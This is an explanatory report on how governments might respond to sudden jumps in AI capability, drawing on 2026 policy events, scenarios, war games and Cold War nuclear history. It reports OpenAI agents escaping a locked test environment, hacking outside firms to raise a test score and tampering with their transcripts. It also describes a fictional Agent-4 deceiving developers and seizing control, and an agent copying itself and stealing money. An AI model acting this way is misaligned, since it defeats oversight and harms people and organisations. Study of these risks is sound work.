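# Would a government pause or accelerate frontier AI development after a capability shock?

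## What is a capability shock, and what can a government do about one?

A capability shock is a sudden jump in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, large enough that a government must decide how to respond. Most such jumps come from frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China.

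A company trains a frontier model by running vast quantities of data through it on compute, meaning chips and data centres. One training run can take three months or more. The company then tests the model, usually uses it internally, and later releases it to customers. A government can intervene at any of these stages, and a rule about release need not apply to training or internal use.

Internal use matters more than it did a few years ago because laboratories now hand much of their own research to their models. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes the end point of this trend as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable.

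A capability shock can be sudden for two reasons. A model may acquire an ability abruptly, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists among the reasons AI is hard to predict. Or a laboratory may have watched the ability grow for months before ministers learn of it in a single briefing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies, and that an acceleration there could catch a government unprepared.

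### Three kinds of shock

A domestic laboratory may show that its model can do something new. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method of attacking mathematical problems on which some encryption depends, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The company said that the result allowed no practical attack, and outside reviewers agreed. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the reviewers found the method would need far more computing power against the standards in use than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The danger in a shock of this kind is that somebody with access to the model, or to a stolen copy, will use the new ability to do harm.

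An AI system may also cause an incident through loss of control, without any outsider misusing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200 and reports that they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

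If a rival state makes the breakthrough, the danger is falling behind. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) judged that American laboratories were ahead but that their lead might not last, because it rests mainly on better access to compute and China is determined to close that gap. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use very fast AI progress to turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this would have a reason to act first.

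The kind of shock may therefore matter as much as its size. If officials fear misuse, they can keep the model off the market and let the laboratory continue training. Blocking release would not have helped in July, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests. After a foreign breakthrough, a government that held back its own laboratories would widen the gap unless the rival stopped too. So a modest incident at home could push a government towards restraint, while a much larger advance abroad could push it to accelerate. Real cases also combine different kinds of shock. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which made a domestic research issue a matter of foreign rivalry as well.

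### Five responses

Broadly, a government can do five things:

- It can accelerate, for instance by funding data centres and hurrying through permits for the power stations that supply them.
- It can pause, by ordering companies to stop training or releasing their most capable models, a power that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked lawmakers to create in November 2026, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.
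- It can take control of the laboratories, as the White House began to do in a small way in July 2026 if two people who spoke to CNBC were right that it was dictating which companies could use the newest models.
- It can strengthen defences, as the NSA did in December 2026 when it urged agencies that work with national security systems to upgrade their encryption.
- It can wait, leaving the laboratories alone while officials gather information.

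Under soft nationalisation, the state gains increasing control over privately owned laboratories through access, reporting, contracts and release decisions. Under hard nationalisation, it owns or directly runs them. The boundary between soft nationalisation and ordinary regulation is debatable. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries the CNBC report, also reports a White House official's denial that the administration approves releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the government had not published.

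A government can also wait, which is often tempting because experts disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive and what form it will take. *Radical Optionality* points out that delay carries its own risks.

Governments can combine all of these responses, and such combinations are neither simply a pause nor simply an acceleration. A government may block the release of one model and, in the same month, subsidise the data centres that will train the next, which would slow public access while speeding up the technology. In the week of the CNBC report, the White House also launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities, so it was tightening control and building defences at the same time. Amodei's November proposals combine a power to halt development at home with tighter limits on chip exports.

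What a government would do, what it should do and what it could do are separate questions. Goldstein thinks a collective effort to restrain AI is worth attempting, but he expects China to stay out of it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to pace automated research, but their recommendation is not evidence that any government will use them. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. The paper also favours doing so, but its claim about feasibility could be true even if no president ever tried.

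### What a pause can stop

The word "pause" covers very different measures. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI could still train a successor. News reports can blur the difference between delaying release and delaying training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described Anthropic's step of 30 November as a delayed release, while The Business Times reported that the company had also put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Delaying pretraining slows a laboratory's gains in capability, which continue in private if it delays only a release. Anthropic's delay was not a government pause, because the company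 chose it and could end it.

A halt to training needs a rule that inspectors can check. The AI Futures Project's simplest version would forbid companies to improve any frontier model, including models they never release. One way to enforce this is to require companies to use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests, which leaves none for training. The AI Futures Project acknowledges two gaps: companies could stockpile training data before the halt, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

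Milder versions slow the work down. One would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Amodei wants a similar rule with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The most ambitious version sets a limit on risk and has outside assessors judge whether a company has exceeded it. The project's authors think this is the best regime if a government does it well, and the one most vulnerable to a government that is incompetent or has a grudge against a particular company.

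A pause may cover one model or all of them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not restrict any competitor's models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order after 18 days. Such an order can contain a particular danger, but probably not for long. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so another laboratory may soon have a model that can do the same things.

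The last distinction is between one state acting alone and several acting together. Anthropic's June report says that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The AI Futures Project also wants an international arrangement eventually, but thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would be worthwhile in the meantime. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The two positions differ on how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, starts with the companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops the related research, other developers are notified and stop too, and work resumes once adequate precautions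 are in place.

### How long a government has to decide

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues, drawing on figures from the research group METR, report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. Anthropic's own figure is roughly four months. If the length doubled every three to four months, it would grow eight to sixteen times while a legislature spent a year on a bill.

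A second figure bears on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company measured this itself, so the number deserves some caution, but the rise would still be large even with a fair amount of error. Given these rates and the gap of a few months between competing laboratories, governments seem to have little time to make a useful decision about a new capability. Officials may have only weeks to learn of it, check it and agree on a response before a second laboratory has it too.

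Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask how much shorter the time could get. Their September 2026 paper examines the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Better models act as a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better models. Chan and colleagues focus on software because hardware takes years to manufacture, while a laboratory can put an improved model back to work almost at once.

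They model the loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $E$ the amount of effective research labour, $\lambda$ the return on adding more labour, and $\beta$ a measure of how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. Once AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and progress accelerates if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With average estimates of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

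That figure assumes full automation, which no laboratory has reached, and leaves out shortages of compute and data. The estimates of $r$ come from three subfields of AI research, and for two of them the 90% range extends below 1. They also come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may credit software with gains that hardware made possible. Training time could also slow progress. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks, while a frontier training run takes three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far this can go, according to the paper. Some computer scientists doubt the whole argument. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big companies were joining a "hype train".

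Even a much weaker acceleration would strain existing procedures. The executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies a voluntary 30-day window to review new models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If AI progress became three times faster, those 30 days would bring as much progress as three months do now, and if it became ten times faster, as much as ten months do. Some defences would also fall behind more than others. Chan and colleagues expect digital defences to have some chance of keeping up with digital attacks, because AI can speed up both, but a designed virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Digital defences can also be slow to change. American and British authorities aim to move to new encryption by the start of 2031, according to WSVN's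 *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare responded to the NSA's warning by moving its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

### Who decides

Companies usually learn of a capability shock first because they use new models internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or fail to specify what companies must report. The NSA issued its encryption advisory after private warnings from frontier companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). If the companies had waited another month to warn the agency, the government would have responded a month later.

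Security agencies can then judge the threat, within the limits of their expertise. They may also give mixed signals. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA on a "significant threat", but also quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a federal body that works on AI testing and standards. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials.

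A president or prime minister can move faster than a legislature but may have few formal powers available. The June order gave the U.S. government no authority to block a model's launch. In August, the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for outsiders to know what would trigger a stronger response.

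Legislators tend to learn of capability shocks late. Hours before Anthropic published its encryption papers, two House Democrats were still asking a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with the companies and the agencies. Yet Amodei's two main requests are for laws that would create a power to halt development and impose a waiting period before new models help train their successors. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterms and public concern about AI had made such laws more likely.

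## What do published scenarios and exercises predict?

Researchers have few real cases of governments reacting to a capability shock, so some write detailed scenarios of the next few years and others run exercises in which people play presidents and chief executives. In most of this work, the government becomes more involved with the AI labs. It rarely stops training, and when it slows AI down, it usually does so by restricting releases or supervising one company.

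### A vote on whether to slow down

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of these scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, produced it with his AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. Other companies are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

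In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government acts first. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research by making companies share what they know. Over the following year, the country's best researchers join a group that is led by DeepCent and has almost half of China's AI compute. The US government does much less. The Defense Department starts to buy more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but procurement rules slow it down.

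The crisis comes in the second half of 2027. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, gives the sequence:

1. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its latest model. Outside testers show that someone could adapt it to help make biological weapons.
2. In August, officials realise that an intelligence explosion is under way. They tighten export controls, brief close allies and discuss nationalising the data centres of OpenBrain's weaker American competitors.
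3. In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, working at 50 times human speed. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is deceiving its developers and putting its own goals ahead of their instructions.
4. In October, the story reaches *The New York Times*. The public is angry, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of government officials and company executives takes charge of oversight.
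5. The committee then votes on whether to pause or keep racing, and in November the two endings part.

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain, and humanity eventually dies out. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the AI first directs a huge expansion of robot production, then releases a bioweapon once it has enough robots.

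In the slowdown ending, the US government centralises compute and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company switches to models whose reasoning humans can read, which lets researchers catch misbehaviour as it develops. It still builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but this AI obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. Even the cautious choice therefore looks more like soft nationalisation than a halt to frontier AI, with the state using its new control to make one project more careful.

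The six-to-four vote is not an estimate of the odds. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say the scenario aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation.

The result depends heavily on OpenBrain's lead. If one company is well ahead, a committee can slow the American frontier by slowing that company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. If a committee then slowed only OpenBrain, a rival would take the lead within weeks. The follow-up also casts doubt on whether OpenBrain could shut down Agent-4 as easily as it does in the slowdown ending.

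The pace of progress matters almost as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues think AI could plausibly advance up to about five times slower or faster than in their 2027 scenario. At a fifth of the speed, the two months between Agent-4's arrival and the vote would become ten. That might be long enough for Congress to do more than issue subpoenas, and for another country to respond to an offer of talks.

Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports an update to the scenario that moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story. The update doesn't test the scenario's political predictions, but early evidence suggests that the government is intervening more than the scenario predicted. By June 2026 the real administration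 was approving customers for a new OpenAI model one by one, whereas in the story Washington's main step that year is to buy more AI.

### What players do when they have to choose

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, the players make the decisions, whereas a written story contains only those its authors chose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

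Players form four teams, representing the governments of the United States and China and a large technology company from each country. A turn represents about two years. Each turn, a team may take up to two policy actions of its own invention and must decide how to divide its research effort. It can keep its actions and its research choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Scores track each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and all of them can lose. The most advanced AI in the game can transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to learn whether it is safe.

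The facilitators describe how often things happened without giving exact counts:

| What happened | How often, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed by backing companies | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, which often required nationalisation or a formal partnership | A large minority |
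| Companies' progress outran government policy | Most games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
| A team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is the most striking because facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game, and many of the players already knew about AI safety. However, players near the end of a game have less reason to be patient than executives whose companies will still exist next year. Some teams paused development before AI reached human level, and those games often turned out better, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is "perhaps less realistic".

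In the games, governments usually regulated after the damage had begun. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing the most advanced systems in the game. In some games, a government took strong early action on safety and then lost interest, and the facilitators suspect that only a warning shot would revive its interest. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the late regulation is partly a product of the rules. They also left out games with a newer feature that lays out possible policies, which might have helped the government teams, since they often struggled to think of effective regulation.

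Governments tended to seek control of companies late in the game. Chinese teams could take over a company completely. American teams more often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment and the state protected it with military force. They very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard as a legal way to take control of firms critical to national security. The rules also influenced this behaviour, because an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass an extra test representing opposition in Congress or a court challenge.

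### Which shocks lead to which response

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. They allow a closer comparison because the same writers describe governments facing very different shocks.

In "Diplomacy," governments restrain AI development more than in the other scenarios here. In late 2027 a popular AI agent, Nova, copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams before its developer and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. The president calls on American companies to pause further deployments. By mid-2028, after an international summit, work on more capable models has resumed. Early in 2029 another developer announces that it cannot safely release its newest model. It asks Washington and Beijing to ban all models above a set level of capability, including those that companies use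 only internally.

Some of the president's advisers fear AI most, while others fear China most. He and his Chinese counterpart compromise by blocking the public release of more capable models without banning development. In one ending, dozens of countries later sign a treaty that requires developers of advanced AI to hold a licence. In the other, a new president approves a twelve-month exception for government research in 2031. China copies the exception within days, and military officials on both sides treat the twelve months as a sprint.

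In "Arms race", the shock is a useful new ability. An American company shows the National Security Council in 2026 that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A Chinese competitor is close behind. The president secretly brings the three leading American laboratories together in government-owned data centres, and China forms its own consortium when it finds out. When China proposes a joint pause on military AI in 2028, the United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. In one ending, the United States agrees to pause some military programmes, but only after a nuclear standoff over Taiwan.

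In "Take-off", governments do not halt AI even after a shock that kills people. Terrorists use a freely downloadable model to help engineer a virus, which they release at an airport in 2029. Governments impose a lockdown, crack down on biology laboratories and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. By then, a halt to training would not have removed the model the terrorists used. Both governments had also spent years giving their leading companies subsidies and better access to chips.

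Progress is slower in "Plateau" and "Big AI", and governments in both scenarios concentrate on open models, which anyone can download and alter. In one ending of "Plateau", the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models after a wave of cyberattacks. In "Big AI", the US government restricts open models after fake videos of the president circulate.

Together, the scenarios suggest that an AI acting on its own leads to limits on release, a breakthrough with a rival close behind leads to a state project, and misuse leads to better defences. These outcomes are plausible, but the writers largely chose them in advance. "Diplomacy" lists "a crisis sparks international cooperation" among its assumptions, and "Arms race" starts from the assumption that no country can verify what another is doing.

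These scenarios also do not independently confirm *AI 2027*. The centre thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for their advice. In both works, China builds a national AI centre beside a giant power station, and Chinese spies delay stealing an American model because they expect only one chance. Events that appear in both works are therefore little more than one piece of evidence.

### Four strategic paths

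*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the choices more abstractly. The institute, a California non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, divides the possible responses to advanced AI into four paths and rates the danger of each. "Lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

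| Path | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI everywhere, and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
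| Threat of sabotage | States keep AI slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The researchers favour the first path, which would require governments to be able to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They admit it would be difficult to carry out and that a halt might have to last decades. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want an off switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security. The national project draws on ideas from Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

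These are judgements about what governments should do. The table rates how dangerous each path is, not how likely a government is to take it. The institute's researchers do make one broad prediction in the agenda, that light-touch government will give way to greater state involvement as AI gains military and economic importance. Events in 2026 fit that prediction, although greater involvement could lead to a halt as easily as to a national project.

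A government can use the threat of sabotage to slow foreign laboratories without restricting its own. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the side that is behind attacks to stop the leader. In "Arms race", an American cyberattack on the power supply of China's AI centre gains only a month, and China retaliates against power grids near American data centres. The institute's researchers also doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would stay stable. Each side must be able to see and damage the other's projects, which is easier while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in one place.

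Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's team wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies share nearly everything except the trained models themselves so that outsiders can check their work. The team set this out in another story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the story as one in which a deal bans runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of safety work. The economy still roughly doubles every year, so this is a slowdown only compared with the alternative.

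JD Vance, the American vice-president, has read *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Under Plan A, both countries would slow down together, which addresses that objection but does not make either government more likely to sign an agreement.

### Probability forecasts

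No reliable published forecast gives the probability that a government will order a pause, or nationalise a laboratory, by a stated date. *AI 2027* gives dates but describes only one possible future. The Centre for Future Generations gives figures for computing power and automated research but not for political decisions.

Forecasting a pause is difficult partly because forecasters must decide what counts as one. Under a loosely worded question, both the Commerce Department's 18-day order on Anthropic's models and the request that OpenAI stagger a release might count as pauses, although neither stopped any training.

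A better question would specify which government must act, whether its order must cover training or only release, and how long the order must last. It would also require the order to be legally binding. One example is "Will the US government forbid at least one company to train a more capable model for 90 days or longer before the end of 2028?" A nationalisation question based on majority ownership would exclude the partnerships that American teams usually formed in Intelligence Rising, while one based on government "control" might already cover release decisions in 2026. A secret project like the one in "Arms race" could also begin before the deadline without forecasters knowing to resolve the question as "yes".

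### How much weight exercises can bear

The people who played Intelligence Rising came mostly from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies. The list of groups that arranged games has no separate category for governments. Half of the games took place in Britain or had mainly British participants, and only seven were in the United States. A student playing the president does not face voters, a hostile Congress or the consequences of a decision. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, which weakens one of their findings, that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements on AI.

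The records have limits too. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Even a perfect record would show only how often a certain kind of player chose to race under certain rules. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises but turns them into a single story, so readers cannot see how many groups voted to slow down.

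The designers claim less for their work than some readers do. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching exercise. The Centre for Future Generations wants officials to test policies against several futures and keep those that hold up in most of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture makes them notice questions they had missed. According to Lawfare, one version of their method, which they call "scenario scrutiny", is to write out in detail how a policy proposal might work in practice. An author who does this for a pause soon has to decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when a company refuses.

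This defence is reasonable, and the games support it best on information. Government teams kept reacting to the last generation of AI because they had not anticipated the next one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that developers should be required to be more open, at least with officials, and that states need technical staff who can reach a view independently of the companies. Real governments have the same weakness. The NSA, for example, issued its encryption warning only after companies had alerted it.

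The games also show which decisions officials would have to improvise if they hadn't planned ahead. When an American team turned to nationalisation near the end of a game, it had little time to decide who would run the company or what limits would apply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore suggest that governments study the option early and write safeguards into it, even if they never expect to use it.

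## When have governments sped up after a technological shock?

Officials in the early Cold War had far more at stake than the players in a game, and they left records of their reasons. The Soviet drive for an atomic bomb after Hiroshima, the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and the American response to Sputnik show how governments come to accelerate and why the people who wanted restraint lost. All three cases ended in acceleration, so they can't show how often governments accelerate.

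### The Soviet Union after Hiroshima

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Soviet leaders already knew about the American atomic bomb project from their spies. They had run a small atomic laboratory since 1943, and in May 1945 they had ordered uranium production to increase. The bombing showed them that the bomb worked and that the United States was willing to use it.

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin's war cabinet put all Soviet atomic work under a Special Committee of nine men chaired by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police (State Defense Committee, 20 August 1945). The Wilson Center describes the Special Committee's authority as "practically unlimited". The committee had its own account at the State Bank and ten days to propose which laboratories and factories it should take over. No outside body could interfere with the project or ask about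 it without special permission. The people's commissar of munitions left his post to run the new atomic industry, and Beria took charge of all Soviet atomic espionage abroad.

Nobody made an organised case for restraint. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, complained to Stalin about Beria and left the project within months. He objected to how Beria ran it and to copying the Americans, but he did not ask Stalin to give up the bomb.

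Beria preferred copying the American bomb, which was the faster route. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) tasked a new design bureau with developing two bombs, code-named "jet engines". One was a counterpart of the plutonium bomb the Americans had tested in New Mexico, and the other of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The state also built a plutonium centre in the southern Urals, partly with prison labour. The Soviet Union tested its plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin's decree.

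### How Washington learned of the Soviet test

The American response is more revealing because senior officials put their arguments for restraint in writing. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* is an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. It describes how the news arrived in early September, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive particles on a filter. The detection system had raised many false alarms in its first year, so the Air Force sent out more planes and asked Britain to collect samples too.

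By 14 September most people who knew about the samples believed that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, sided with the 5% of experts who doubted it. A panel under the scientist Vannevar Bush confirmed the test on 19 September, but President Truman still wanted to delay an announcement because Britain had just devalued the pound and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting. But about 300 people already knew, and AEC officials feared a leak. Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September and recalled that scientists had long expected other countries to catch up. The press reported that the Soviet Union had done so about two years earlier than American intelligence had predicted.

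The AEC at first proposed to expand its existing production of material for atomic bombs. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Congress that this could include adding to a uranium plant at a cost of up to $350 million. Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought this far too little.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a fuel of light atoms, which fuse, and its power grows with the amount of fuel. American scientists had studied it since 1942 without finding a design that worked. Strauss explained it to Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who found that Truman seemed never to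 have heard of it. Truman was interested at once and wanted the question brought to him quickly.

Scientists were lobbying too. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew from Berkeley to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, to see Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate. Nobody yet knew how to design the weapon, so Teller suggested that they press for a reactor to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that it would probably need. They took the proposal to Washington and had lunch with McMahon on 10 October. By then, 17 days after Truman's announcement, what had been a slow research topic had sponsors in the laboratories, the AEC and Congress, and they had something specific to request.

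### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee, the US Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the meeting. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super.

They gave an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But calculation alone could not show whether a design would work, and the only way to find out was to build one and explode it. A government therefore could not study the weapon thoroughly before deciding whether to have it. If a design worked, the size of the explosion would depend only on how much fuel a ship or aircraft could carry.

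Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super. They argued that a weapon with no upper limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide. They did not think an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super of its own. They also thought the United States might set an example by holding back, and so help limit "the totality of war".

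The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors because a working bomb required a test, which American instruments would probably detect. If another country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

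Both groups proposed giving up one nuclear weapon while accelerating work on others. In the same report, all eight members urged the AEC to study new plants for bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman the views of the five AEC commissioners, who had split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed development for the time being. Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union through secret diplomacy, and to proceed with development if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean warned that a public renunciation could give Moscow a monopoly.

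Although their votes differed, all five commissioners accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build the Super in about the same time as the United States, which favoured haste. They also accepted that by 1956 the weapon might add little to the area that American bombers could destroy in retaliation, which suggested that the United States could safely wait.

### Why restraint lost

Supporters of the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, needed to show only that the Soviet Union might build it, while opponents had to show that it would not or that it would not matter much if it did. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon attacked the claim that it would not matter. He argued that if the Super did no more than atomic bombs, there was no reason to object to it in particular, and that if it was a new order of weapon, its military value had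 to be decisive. He calculated that one Super able to destroy 1,000 square miles would do the work of 143 atomic bombs. Its development might cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime atomic project.

The scientists reasonably answered that a weapon can be uniquely destructive without being uniquely useful if most of the extra destruction falls on civilians. McMahon acknowledged the claim that Moscow and Leningrad, the two chief Soviet cities, covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. He replied that a Super could also destroy troops, fleets and scattered airfields, and would still work if it missed its target by ten miles. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people.

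McMahon's argument about verification was stronger. Since 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, the United States had insisted that no agreement was safe without inspection. Fermi and Rabi were asking it to accept a promise instead. McMahon pointed out that a country could make tritium secretly in dozens of small reactors. If Washington relied on detecting a test, it would learn that it was behind only when its rival had nearly finished the weapon.

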